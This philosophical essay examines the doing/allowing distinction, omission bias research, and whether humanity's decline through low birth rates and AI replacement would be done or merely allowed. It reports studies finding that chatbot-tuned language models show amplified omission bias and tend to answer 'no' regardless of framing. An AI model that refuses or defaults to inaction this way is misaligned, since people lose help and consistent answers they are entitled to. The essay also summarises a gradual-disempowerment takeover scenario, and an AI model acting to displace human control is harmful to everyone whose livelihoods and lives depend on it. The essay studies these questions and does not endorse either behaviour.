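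Woollard makes the test more exact by separating the events in a sequence from its background conditions. The boulder's rolling down the hill is part of the sequence that leads to Victor's death, while the absence of a wall that would have saved him is only a background condition. Positive facts (that something is the case) can be part of a sequence, but negative facts (that something is not the case) are normally conditions. An agent does harm if a fact about his conduct is part of the sequence, and merely allows it if his conduct is relevant only through a condition. Bob merely allows harm when he drives past Victor, because his only link to the death is that his car was not in the way. Sassan does harm because his shot is part of the sequence that kills Victor, regardless of who else was waiting to kill him.

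People can sometimes still prevent a harm that they have set in motion. Suppose a woman put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. If she keeps quiet, she will let herself become a killer. Jason Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so her silence is worse than merely allowing a death. But if five people were about to drink the tea, it would still be wrong for her to drive over an unconscious man blocking the road in order to warn them. So letting herself become a killer is not as hard to justify as killing someone now. Charlotte Unruh argues that such cases often arise with future generations, as when people decide whether to limit the damage from their past carbon emissions.

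### Removing a barrier

Foot counted enabling harm, by removing a barrier to it, as a way of allowing it. McMahan's cases suggest that this is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In one, a person jumps from a burning building toward a net that a firefighter has put below. An enemy who takes the net away does harm, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two people jumping from another building, he merely allows harm to the first person. Similarly, an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a patient's respirator kills the patient, whereas a doctor who switches it off with official approval lets the patient die.

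McMahan concludes that someone who removes a barrier merely allows harm if he provided the barrier himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or has not yet begun to work. A firefighter who moves his own net before anyone lands in it therefore allows harm, while an enemy who takes the net away does harm, because he didn't provide it. Similarly, if a woman's accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of her income to save lives in a poor village, and she phones to stop him, she refuses to help the villagers but doesn't kill them.

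Woollard thinks that whether removing a barrier to harm counts as doing or allowing harm depends on who owns the barrier. Suppose that the interest on the woman's savings has been going to the village automatically for over a year and the villagers have been living on it. If she withdraws the money, she is only ending her help, even though the aid needed nothing more from her. She may still have a duty to give notice. If the money belonged to the villagers, taking it would be doing them harm. In the same way, if a car happens to be shielding Victor from the boulder and Bob drives it away, he merely allows harm if the car is his own but does harm if it is Victor's.

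This makes the line between doing and allowing depend partly on the moral question of who is entitled to what. People who disagree about whether a river belongs to the farmers downstream may also disagree about whether a company that diverts it is harming them or ceasing to help them. Woollard does not see this as a defect, because she thinks the distinction is meant to mark where one person intrudes on another.

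Other philosophers treat all such cases alike. Quinn and Bennett count them as doing harm. Samuel Rickless counts them as allowing it, and suggests that the enemy with the net seems to do harm only because he is malicious. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them in a category of their own. Barry and Øverland hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments by Barry and colleagues in which people also treated enabling as a separate category, much as some students did with the rock holding back a parked car.

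Removing a barrier to harm does not always count as merely allowing the harm. In many guns, pulling the trigger removes a catch that holds back a spring, but nobody thinks that shooting a person merely allows their death. Woollard argues that the catch is part of how the gun kills, as well as a barrier, because without it the spring would never have been under pressure.

### Protection from imposition

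With this account of doing and allowing, Woollard tries to answer Howard-Snyder's question of why the line should fall there. Her argument is about what it takes for something to belong to someone, in a sense that covers a borrowed car as well as a person's own body. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A thing belongs to you only if your needs and wishes count for more than other people's in deciding what happens to it.
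2. This requires two protections. Others must not normally affect the thing without your consent, and you must not normally have to put it at their service.
3. Doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim. A duty not to allow harm intrudes on the person who would have to help, by requiring the use of their body or property.
4. So if anything belongs to anyone, doing harm must be harder to justify than allowing it.
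5. At least one thing belongs to each person, namely their body.

Priority for the upper half of the body would not give people these protections, and neither would a rule that made allowing harm as hard to justify as doing it. If you stand beside me with a spare umbrella while I get soaked, you have not overridden my say over my body. You would have done so only if I also had authority over your umbrella and your arm. My control over what is mine has to end where your control over what is yours begins, and Woollard thinks the distinction between doing and allowing marks that boundary.

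Defenders of equal treatment can reject the fifth step, or accept it in a weaker sense. They might say that your body is yours because you have the use of it whenever nobody else needs it badly. Woollard thinks that if your say over your body disappears whenever something important is at stake, recognising it is little more than lip service. Others may think that nobody can ask for more when lives are at stake. She presents her defence as conditional, and says that a complete theory would still have to explain why our bodies belong to us. A reviewer of her later book also suspects, in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, that her test fails to count some clear cases of doing harm.

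Her argument starts from what people may demand of one another, while Samuel Scheffler's starts from the agent. He argues that to hold yourself to any moral requirement, you have to see yourself as in charge of your own conduct, and so you already take a special responsibility for what you do. The difference matters if the agent is a machine. Kamm observes that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can, so reasons based on the victim apply equally to both. However, reasons based on the agent's point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences.

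### Could the difference be real but unimportant?

Bennett thinks his test captures the main difference behind talk of doing and allowing, and that this difference obviously has no moral weight. If you could have prevented a death and did not, it hardly seems to matter whether most or only a few of the other things you could have done would also have led to that death.

Bennett also tries to explain why people think otherwise. When most ways of behaving would avoid a harm, it is usually easy to avoid, and it is worse to be responsible for a harm you could easily have avoided. It is usually easy to avoid killing people and often hard to save them, so killing is usually worse than letting die. When the two are equally difficult, Bennett thinks this moral difference disappears. Saving someone is sometimes easier than not killing someone. Throwing a lifebelt takes a moment, whereas someone whose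 car has lost its brakes may have to cling to a tree with all his strength to keep the car from running over a pedestrian.

Most of Bennett's critics agree that the difference he describes has no moral weight, and conclude that he must have described the wrong one. Woollard thinks it may have some moral weight. If Bob must not push the boulder, he can do almost anything else. If he must stop it, he has to put his car in a particular place at a particular moment, and so has to use it to meet someone else's need. This is a good answer in ordinary cases. But Henry has to sit perfectly still to avoid killing Bill, so his duty not to do harm leaves him hardly any freedom.

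Kagan argues more broadly that the tests for doing and allowing either misclassify obvious cases or pick out something that could not matter. The king and his brother are one of his examples. He also shows that the test fails if we refine it to ask whether the harm would have happened had the agent reacted differently. Maude would have lived if I had reacted differently, whether I held her under or watched her drown when I could have saved her, so the refined test no longer separates doing from allowing.

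The sequence test avoids this problem because it does not ask what would have happened otherwise. But it relies on a distinction between positive and negative facts that Woollard does not fully analyse. She borrows Bennett's analysis, on which a positive fact rules out most of the alternatives, to show that some analysis is possible. Her answer to Kagan is therefore partial, and its strength depends on whether someone can explain the distinction without relying on judgements about doing and allowing.

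Another reason to keep the distinction is that anyone who thinks the right act is sometimes not the one with the best results needs it, or something to replace it. Many philosophers doubt that doing harm is worse than allowing it and are not very worried about this, but Woollard argues in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist* that they should be.

### Whose claims, and how much they can outweigh

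Foot bases the distinction on rights, Quinn on a person's say over their own body, and Woollard on protection from imposition, all of which belong to particular people. Woollard also considers a rare and beautiful tree, which has no belongings and no say. Destroying the tree is still harder to justify than letting it die, because the sacrifice needed to save it can justify my refusing, but it is usually wrong to destroy it just to spare myself a sacrifice. However, I may destroy one rare tree to save several others, whereas I may not kill one person to save several, because people, unlike trees, have claims against being harmed.

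Killing everyone alive would violate billions of such claims. If the end of humanity is also a loss beyond what happens to these people, nobody could complain of that further loss, and in this respect it is more like the loss of the tree. Someone could still have a strong reason not to cause it, but that reason would come from how bad the loss was. Defenders of the doctrine could not appeal to humanity's rights over its own body.

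Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a problem about people in the distant future. Almost anything we do now will set off chains of events that harm somebody in ways nobody can foresee. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we seem to have reason to do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that the equal chance of benefiting people doesn't solve the problem, because doing good has no special weight to set against the special weight of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only if the act raises somebody's risk of harm, judged beforehand. Her reply again makes the doctrine depend on what happens to particular people.

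Most defenders also accept that the distinction can be outweighed. Foot says she is not arguing that we may never injure one person to help others "whatever the balance of good and evil", and that it is "another matter" when a great many people are involved. Woollard describes the constraint on doing harm as significant but not absolute. Neither says how many lives would override it. McMahan doubts that the constraint is strong even when few lives are at stake. In a passage quoted on the web page *doing and allowing*, he asks whether how someone acts on a single occasion could credibly matter more than a whole human life, which is the additional loss if we let two people die rather than kill one.

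The permission to allow harm has limits too. Woollard thinks you must use your car to drive someone with a heart attack to hospital, even if this will badly damage the car. She suggests that people have to make large sacrifices in an emergency in front of them, but only regular, moderate ones for a continuing problem such as poverty. A decline in population over many centuries looks more like poverty than like a heart attack, so on her view each person might owe only a modest contribution to preventing it. But modest contributions from several billion people would help a great deal, and someone who refused to make one could not defend this by saying they were only allowing humanity to end.

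## When is judging acts more harshly than omissions a mistake?

Quinn and Woollard think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist behind many of the experiments on tennis players and vaccines, thinks people often make an error when they judge a harmful act to be worse than an equally harmful omission. Whether he is right depends on his standard for what counts as an error.

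### Baron's standard

In *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, Baron (1994) defends a simple form of consequentialism: the best decision is the one with the best expected consequences for people's goals. Goals are whatever people use to rank states of affairs, such as staying alive or keeping friends. He calls a systematic departure from this standard a bias. If a disease kills ten children in 10,000 and a vaccine kills five, refusing the vaccine means more dead children, so by this standard a general reluctance to vaccinate is a bias.

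Baron also argues for the standard. People express norms to get others to follow them, so he asks which norms we have reason to spread, setting aside the moral rules we already hold because those are in dispute. One possible norm forbids only harmful acts. A broader one also forbids harmful omissions, so people must help whenever not helping would do more harm overall than helping. If others followed the narrower norm, you would lose all the help they could have given you with little sacrifice, so Baron concludes that you should want them to follow the broader one.

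He applies this to a girl who could be harmed by either the disease or the vaccine. She wants to live, so she has reason to want whoever decides for her to choose the smaller risk, even if that person dislikes causing harm by acting. When Baron presented an argument of this kind to participants in a 1992 study, the bias largely disappeared. The argument may have persuaded them, or they may have noticed which answer the researcher preferred.

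The standard allows some distinctions between acts and omissions. If most patients in some condition would want doctors to withhold treatment but not to kill them, a doctor who doesn't know what a patient wants has a reason to treat the two differently. Spranca and colleagues, including Baron, also accept that the distinction is usually sensible, because acts tend to show worse intentions. They think it is a mistake to keep drawing it when the intentions are the same.

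### What the standard assumes

Defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing deny that only consequences matter, so showing that their judgements depart from consequentialism shows only that they aren't consequentialists. Spranca and colleagues say they use the term "omission bias" because they assume there is no moral difference between the acts and omissions they compare. They define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones, and note that people can have such a bias without acknowledging it even after reflection. By that definition, Quinn could have been biased even after a lifetime of thinking about the distinction.

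Baron's argument about norms is meant to avoid this problem, but it assumes that norms exist to help people achieve their goals. Quinn thinks norms about harm also determine who has a say over a person's body. Suppose six people are each equally likely to be the one healthy person in a hospital where the other five need organs. If surgeons may kill the healthy person for organs, each of the six has a five in six chance of living, compared with one in six if they may not. Someone who wanted only to live should prefer the rule that allows the killing. Many people would still refuse to live under it, and not just because they would be afraid to see a doctor.

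Baron could reply that his standard counts the wish not to be killed for other people's benefit, because that wish is a goal. But he excludes goals that come from people's moral beliefs, and he doubts that many people have a separate, non-moral goal that opposes harmful acts but not harmful omissions. A defender of the distinction would answer that excluding moral beliefs leaves out the main reason people object to the surgeons.

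The case of the girl and the vaccine supports Baron much better, because even a defender of the distinction between doing and allowing can agree with him about it. The same child bears both risks, so nobody is sacrificing one person for another. The holder of Quinn's right against harm can waive it, and a girl who understood the figures presumably would. A parent who refuses the safer option for her is therefore hard to defend on either view. Compulsory vaccination is different if it kills some children who would otherwise have lived, because those children die so that others can live.

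*The omission strategy* recounts another example, from work by Ritov and Baron. A truck is taking food to a group of starving people, and someone could send it to a larger group instead. People tend to leave it alone, so more people starve. Baron thinks this is plainly an error. A defender of the distinction between doing and allowing may well agree, if the food belongs to the person sending it and hasn't arrived yet. Diverting the truck would then be like the firefighter moving his own net to catch two people instead of one, which McMahan counts as allowing harm. So people's reluctance to act can go further than the distinction justifies.

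### Did the vaccination studies find a bias at all?

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argue that the vaccination studies had neither convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate nor shown that such a reluctance would be a bias. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate. Two further experiments found problems with the earlier measures that could have made most people appear to oppose vaccination.

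Connolly and Reb found that people's vaccination choices depended more on the regret they expected to feel if things turned out badly than on a general preference for acting or not acting. Some vaccinated to avoid regret, and others refused for the same reason. In two follow-up studies, few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

Even on Baron's view, expected regret makes it harder to prove that refusing the vaccine is a mistake, because he counts potential regret among the harms a decision should take into account. A parent who knows she would never forgive herself if the vaccine killed her child has some reason to refuse it. But her regret would have to matter a great deal to outweigh a doubled risk that her child will die.

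Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, responded to this and similar criticisms with a review and new data. Other researchers had suggested that some people are instead biased towards action, and that apparent omission bias is sometimes a preference for whatever is normal. The two sides' main findings conflict less than they seem to, since a majority can favour vaccination while a sizeable minority refuses because it would rather not act. Spranca and colleagues note that even a rare bias could matter if the people who have it influence important decisions. The criticism also doesn't undermine the tennis result, because participants in that experiment were judging someone else's morality, and Jamison and colleagues got the same result thirty years later.

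### Asking about one choice twice

Someone who turns down a vaccine may dislike acting or may dislike vaccines. The paired-frame test separates these possibilities by asking about one choice twice, with the default reversed. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used paired questions to compare people with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a set of 218 such pairs, called OMIT, for testing models. One of their pairs works like this:

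1. There are two possible outcomes. A driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. It can either die quickly or go on suffering. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely.
2. In the action frame, nothing will happen unless the driver starts it. The friend is waiting for the driver's word. Will the driver have the friend kill the deer?
3. In the omission frame, the same thing will happen unless the driver stops it. The friend is about to kill the deer. Will the driver stop the friend?
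4. The model answers each question separately, and the researchers compare the answers.

There are four possible pairs of answers.

| Have the friend kill it? | Stop the friend? | What happens to the deer | How the researchers classify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | It suffers in the action frame and dies quickly in the omission frame. | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | It dies quickly in the action frame and suffers in the omission frame. | Action bias |
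| Yes | No | It dies quickly in both. | Consistent |
| No | Yes | It suffers in both. | Consistent |

The omission bias rate (OBR) is the share of scenarios with two answers of "no":

OBR = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[(action-frame answer, omission-frame answer) = (no, no)]

*n* is the number of scenarios for which the model gave a usable answer to both questions. The term after the Σ is 1 if both answers were "no" and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the scenarios with two "no" answers. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, answered "no" to both questions in 120 of the 218 scenarios, a rate of 55.0%. It answered consistently in 96 scenarios and "yes" to both questions in the other two. Lee and colleagues calculate the action bias rate and the rate of consistent answers in the same way, and the three rates add up to one.

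Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test is a similar check for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are.

### What the test has found

Eight models in the main OMIT experiment had omission bias rates from 6.3% to 55.0%, and five others ranged from 6.0% to 25.2%. In each of three model families, the larger model had a lower rate than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of the eight but also the highest action bias rate, 22.7%, so reframing still affected it considerably. Newer and stronger models may behave differently.

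These rates overstate how often the models would do nothing in an ordinary dilemma, because Lee and colleagues selected the scenarios to be divisive. They had a language model answer 657 pairs from the point of view of each of five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. They kept a pair only if at least one theory consistently favoured each outcome. The average rate for the eight models was about 30% on the chosen scenarios and about 12% on a random sample of the rejected ones.

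Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the average rate from 30% to 14%, and asking them to state a general moral principle first cut it to 21%. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then imagine the default reversed raised it to 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that initially favours inaction may use its later reasoning to justify that answer. The two prompts that lowered the rate also made the models more likely to answer "yes" both times, so some of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

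A high OMIT rate doesn't necessarily show a preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues always word the questions so that "no" means doing nothing, so a model that answered "no" to every question would get a rate of 100%. Cheung and colleagues found that most models are biased toward answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example based on their study. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. A model that answers "no" to both chooses to stay in the first version and to leave in the second, though the choice is the same.

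People were much less biased than the models. In dilemmas adapted from an online forum, the wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media. Cheung and colleagues also found stronger omission bias in the models than in a representative sample of 285 Americans. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people showed neither bias in the forum dilemmas. This fits Yeung and colleagues' finding that acts and omissions differ less in people's decisions than in their moral judgements, and it is a reason not to assume that many people would choose inaction twice if researchers asked them about humanity's future.

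The models' biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, and Dolan reports that the version trained as a chatbot showed strong biases, while the version without this extra training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. The models' answers are therefore poor evidence about people's intuitions, though some researchers have proposed using models in place of human participants.

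### The test applied to humanity

The two frames for humanity's future might be these:

- **Action frame.** Women have 2.1 children on average, and humanity will continue. You run an agency that could start a programme under which AI systems gradually take over and the average falls to 1.4. Will you start it?
- **Omission frame.** Women have 1.4 children on average, AI systems are gradually taking over, and humanity will fade away. Your agency could start a programme that brings the average back to 2.1. Will you start it?

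Someone who wants humanity to continue would answer "no" and then "yes", while a successionist would answer the reverse. Someone who answers "no" twice lets humanity survive or die out, whichever was going to happen anyway.

People who answered both frames would remember the first when answering the second, so researchers might put each frame to a different group. They could still calculate the minimum share of people who would do nothing in both. If 80% of one group declined to start the replacement, 60% of the other declined to stop the decline, and the groups were otherwise alike, that minimum would be 40% (80 + 60 − 100).

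Some of these people may not be making a mistake. Suppose one of them thinks a world of AI successors would be slightly better than a human one, worth 110 points rather than 100. She also believes that she may not cause a loss unless the gain is at least twice as large. In the action frame, she would cause a loss of 100 for a gain of 110, so she does not start the replacement. In the omission frame, stepping in would give up 110 to save 100, so she lets the decline continue. She answers "no" both times without changing her mind about which world is better or what she may do. A consequentialist who valued the two worlds as she does would answer "yes" to starting the replacement and "no" to stepping in.

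Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally better. It also does not distinguish this woman from someone who avoids acting for no reason. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, discuss a related problem with standard moral dilemmas, in which the option with better consequences is usually an act and the option that follows a moral rule is usually an omission. A participant who chooses the omission may be following the rule or may just prefer inaction. Varying the stakes would help separate these two motives. If the successors' world were worth 250 points, the woman with the rule would start the replacement, while someone with a strong dislike of acting might still refuse.

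Someone could also answer "no" twice because she thinks the two worlds are equally good. Changing from one to the other would take effort and gain nothing, so even Baron would have no reason to criticise her.

The two frames differ in more than the default. Humanity continues in the action frame because people have about two children without anyone's encouragement, whereas in the omission frame it continues only if a programme gets them to have more than they otherwise would. If the programme taxed childless people heavily or made contraceptives hard to get, it would interfere with some of people's most personal choices, and someone who accepts the distinction between doing and allowing would have a reason against acting in both frames. Baron would have to count the harm to people who had children they didn't want, and he would also say "no" to the programme if that harm was great enough.

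A better pair would have the same two outcomes in both frames, as the deer story does. Suppose many couples want another child but cannot afford a bigger flat, and your agency's housing scheme keeps the average at 2.1 without making anyone have a child they don't want. In the action frame, you can scrap the scheme. In the omission frame, your predecessor has signed an order scrapping it next month, and you can cancel the order without giving anything up.

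Answering "no" twice is harder to defend here. If the flats belong to the agency, scrapping the scheme is withdrawing help, which on McMahan's and Woollard's accounts is a way of allowing harm. Letting your predecessor's order stand also allows harm. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore gives you no reason to keep the scheme in one frame and let it end in the other. You might have other reasons, such as a promise to the tenants or a sense that you should respect your predecessor's decision.

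Some OMIT pairs have a similar complication. In one, you have scheduled a bank transfer to repay a relative, and it will go through tomorrow unless you cancel it. The researchers count leaving it alone as inaction, but if the money arrives, you have repaid the debt, not merely allowed someone to repay it. Likewise, a company that started a replacement plan and then did little or nothing more would not be a bystander.

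### Where the intuition comes from

Baron has another way to argue that the distinction is a mistake, which is to explain why people believe in it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Applied to acts and omissions, it runs as follows:

1. People find harmful acts worse than equally harmful omissions because of some psychological process.
2. That process would lead them to find acts worse whether or not acts really were worse.
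3. So the fact that people find acts worse is no evidence that they are.
4. There is no other good evidence, so we should not believe it.

Spranca and colleagues suggest two such processes. One is overgeneralisation. A student who has learned that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height may wrongly apply the rule to a trapezium. Similarly, people may learn that harmful acts are usually more malicious than harmful omissions, and so condemn acts more even when the malice is equal. The other is self-interest. If we are responsible only for the harm we cause by acting, we need not worry about all the people we could have helped.

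A third possible explanation, from DeScioli and colleagues, is that people condemn omissions less because it is hard to prove that someone deliberately did nothing. Whether a third party can prove this doesn't affect how wrong the omission was, so a process that responded only to provability would be a bad guide to morality.

Baron thinks that even moral philosophers are committed to overgeneralised rules, so he doesn't accept their intuitions about cases as evidence. Spranca and colleagues add that in some of the philosophers' cases, the act and the omission differ in other ways too. Suppose a dictator will shoot ten prisoners unless you shoot one. Refusing may be right because giving in would encourage more such threats, not because killing is worse than letting die.

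The argument from the trapezium is incomplete. Anyone can cut up a trapezium and measure the pieces to show that the rule gives the wrong area, but there is no similar way to measure how wrong an omission is. If the rule against harming people is meant to reduce harm, someone who finds the act worse even when the harm is equal is applying the rule too widely. If it is meant to protect each person's say over their own body, as Quinn thinks, the rule still applies when the harm is equal. Premise 2 therefore depends on a view about what morality is for, which is what the two sides disagree about.

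Defenders can also reply that the argument would undermine consequentialist intuitions as well. Consequentialists believe that suffering is bad, that more deaths are worse than fewer and that a stranger's goals count as much as one's own. Evolution would probably have made people hate pain whether or not pain was bad in any deeper sense, and groups that taught their members to care about the common good may have done better than others. If an intuition is not evidence when its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true, consequentialists have no more evidence than their opponents. Baron tries to avoid relying on intuitions by starting from people's goals, but he still needs the claim that norms should serve those goals, and many people would accept that claim only because it seems right to them.

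A more selective argument could avoid this reply by showing that a particular intuition responds to something everybody agrees is irrelevant. The most promising example is DeScioli and colleagues' finding that people condemn omissions more when the omissions leave evidence, although evidence that someone chose not to act may also make people surer that he meant the harm. Premise 4 is also disputed, because Woollard bases her argument for the distinction on the idea that people's bodies belong to them, and not only on reactions to cases.

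People on both sides of the debate about humanity's future can be accused of self-interest. A couple who want one child may find it convenient to think that they do nothing wrong by letting humanity fade. A man of seventy who says that young women have a duty to have more children will not have to fulfil that duty himself. Neither view is necessarily mistaken, but the couple and the man each have reason to re-examine how they reached their opinion.

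### Errors that both sides can recognise

Without settling the dispute between Baron and the defenders of the distinction, we can identify some patterns of judgement that would be errors on both views and some that would be errors on neither.

| Pattern of judgement | An error for Baron? | An error for a defender of doing and allowing? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's answer changes when the researchers reword the same question so that "yes" means doing nothing. | Yes | Yes |
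| Someone lets the housing scheme continue or end depending only on which was going to happen. | Yes, unless both outcomes are equally good | Yes, unless there is some other reason to respect the default |
| Someone refuses to give one person a headache in order to save humanity. | Yes | Yes, since nearly all defenders accept that enough good can outweigh a small harm |
| Someone does nothing in both frames because starting a replacement would wrong people and failing to stop a decline would not. | Yes, unless both outcomes are equally good | No, if the replacement really would wrong people |
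| Someone blames a planner more than a bystander because the planner is more likely to have wanted the harm. | No | No |
| Someone lets a decline continue because only forcing people to have children would stop it. | Not if the force would do more harm than the decline | No |

Changes caused by wording alone are the easiest of these errors to look for. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected language models' moral answers, and concluded that earlier findings about those models' morality do not hold. No moral theory makes the label on an option matter. Surveys about humanity's future should therefore ask people both whether they would stop the decline and whether they would let it continue. If the number who would let humanity fade depended heavily on which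 question they heard, neither figure would reflect people's considered views on doing and allowing.

Wording can also change what people believe about the facts, and in that case it is not a mistake for their answer to change. Readers may take "let humanity fade" to mean a peaceful decline that people have chosen, and "fail to save humanity" to mean an emergency that could be remedied. Someone who condemns only the failure to save may have imagined two different situations and judged both sensibly. Researchers would have to describe the birth rate, the remedy and its cost in the same words each time before they could call the difference a mistake.

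## Would humanity's decline be something people do or something they allow?

Humanity's decline would involve billions of couples, about two hundred governments, the companies that build AI systems, and perhaps the systems themselves, if they can act in the relevant sense. The phrase "letting humanity fade" wrongly suggests a single bystander. Suppose that in a small town in 2150, a couple decides against a second child, and the council closes the primary school, which has eleven pupils left. A company replaces the last bus drivers with AI systems, and another AI system buys the farmland outside the town for a data centre. All of them are involved in the same decline, but some may be bringing it about while others only allow it.

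### Couples who have fewer children

Allowing harm usually means failing to spare somebody a harm when you could have. If a couple have no second child, that child doesn't exist to be harmed or denied help, though someone who thinks possible people have claims to exist could disagree. On other views, the couple can only let down people who exist anyway, such as neighbours who will have fewer nurses in old age, and they contribute very little to that shortage.

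Using contraception doesn't turn not having children into doing harm. Taking a pill every day for twenty years involves about 7,300 actions, but like the rich man who took his wallet back from the thief, the couple are only refusing to provide something, in their case the use of their bodies to have a child. On Woollard's account, the shortage of nurses follows from a negative fact, that certain people were never born, so what the couple did is not part of the sequence of events that harms their neighbours.

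The couple may still be helping to let humanity end, which could be a loss even if it harmed nobody, but they cannot prevent it by themselves. If fertility stayed at 1.4 children per woman, one extra child born today would, on average, add only about a sixtieth of a person to the population ten generations later, because the child's descendants would dwindle like everyone else's.

### Can a group allow what none of its members could prevent?

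People often say that "we" are letting the climate warm, though hardly any of us could stop it alone. Anne Schwenkenbecher (2022), in *Collective inaction, omission, and non-action*, asks when such claims make sense. They can't be true of everything a group leaves undone. She and her readers have not founded a community choir in Vladivostok, for example, but it would be odd to say that they had failed to found one. She thinks that a group has failed to do something together only if two conditions hold:

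- The members could have done it together.
- Each member had sufficient reason to contribute, or other people could reasonably expect the members to do it.

A reason is sufficient if the reasons against acting are not stronger. The members need not know one another or have a plan, as long as there was a good chance that their separate actions would add up to the result.

Schwenkenbecher's simplest example is two sisters at a family Christmas dinner. Hannah sings her half of a duet, but it never occurs to Mona to join in, so together they have failed to sing it. Measles is a more serious example. Babies too young for the vaccine are safe from measles only if about 95% of the population has had it. Vaccination rates in Europe fell, and in 2017 measles cases there rose by 400%. The parents who refused the vaccine presumably didn't mean to endanger other people's babies, and no single refusal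 made a noticeable difference, but Schwenkenbecher thinks their communities collectively failed to keep up the protection. How much blame each member deserves is a separate question, and the parents who did vaccinate may deserve none.

Björn Petersson sets a stricter condition, which Schwenkenbecher rejects. Petersson thinks people are collectively responsible for failing to act only if they could have acted jointly, and that this requires being able to communicate. Billions of couples cannot confer about how many children to have, so on his view they could not be collectively responsible for letting humanity fade.

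Even on Schwenkenbecher's looser account, women might not have failed to save humanity if it faded. To raise the average from 1.4 children to 2.1, seven women in every ten would have to have one more child. That is possible, but the condition that they have sufficient reason to do so is harder to meet. Many women have strong reasons against another pregnancy, and whether humanity's survival gives them a reason in favor depends on how bad its absence would be. Suppose that only two women in ten have sufficient reason to have another child. If all of them did, the average would rise to 1.6 and humanity would go on shrinking. These women could not have saved humanity, and the others did not have sufficient reason to try, so neither group would have failed to save it on Schwenkenbecher's definition.

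Whether people are letting humanity end also depends on when they live. A generation that has 2.1 children per woman keeps humanity going only as long as its descendants do the same, and a generation that has 1.4 leaves its descendants free to have more. Nobody alive in 2100 could settle whether humanity survives. Now suppose that 10,000 people are left, living in one valley, and that most of them would like children but keep putting off having them. They all know that humanity will be gone in little more than a century if nobody has a child, and they can meet to discuss it, so even Petersson could accept that they were letting humanity end. As the population shrinks, it becomes easier to say this of the people who remain, though it may be unfair to say it of the people alive when the decline began.

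Governments are easier to judge than couples, since they can make collective decisions. A government that forbade second children would be doing harm, because it would take away people's say over their own bodies. If it could easily build flats for couples who want another child but doesn't, it is allowing the birth rate to stay low.

### When society stops needing people

In an unplanned fall in births, people might keep control of their affairs to the end. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose that control, and perhaps their lives, without anyone planning it. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

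1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present.
2. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff his police.
3. AI systems that do the work better or more cheaply will remove this need.
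4. Companies and governments will then have less reason to look after people. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the loss of control harder to reverse.
5. People may end up unable to influence what happens or even to obtain what they need to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. They also stress that nobody has to intend humanity's decline. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, so those that keep them tend to drop out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event.

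This process could be gradual but still harsh. AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until food became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%, on top of other risks. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. This is a personal estimate, but it describes a decline in which most people alive today would die early, unlike the usual picture of passive succession.

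Society's need for people works like a barrier against harm, so a company that replaces its workers seems to enable harm by helping to remove that barrier. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, identifies another such barrier. At present, people who care whether humanity survives make many of the decisions that affect its survival. If AI systems without that concern took over those decisions, humanity would lose a safeguard against extinction.

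Suppose forty farmers each own a strip of the forest that protects a village from avalanches. Over thirty years, they all cut down their trees for timber, and then an avalanche buries the village. Philosophers who disagree about removing barriers would also disagree about whether the farmers did harm. Woollard would say that the farmers allowed the harm because they owned the trees, but that they would have done it if the trees had belonged to the village.

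It is harder to say who owns society's need for people. A company owns its machines and can usually decide whom to employ, so it seems to be withdrawing only its own part of the barrier. But the barrier protects everyone, including people who never worked for the company, and it arose because people were useful, without any company intending it. If nobody owns the barrier, Woollard's test gives no clear answer.

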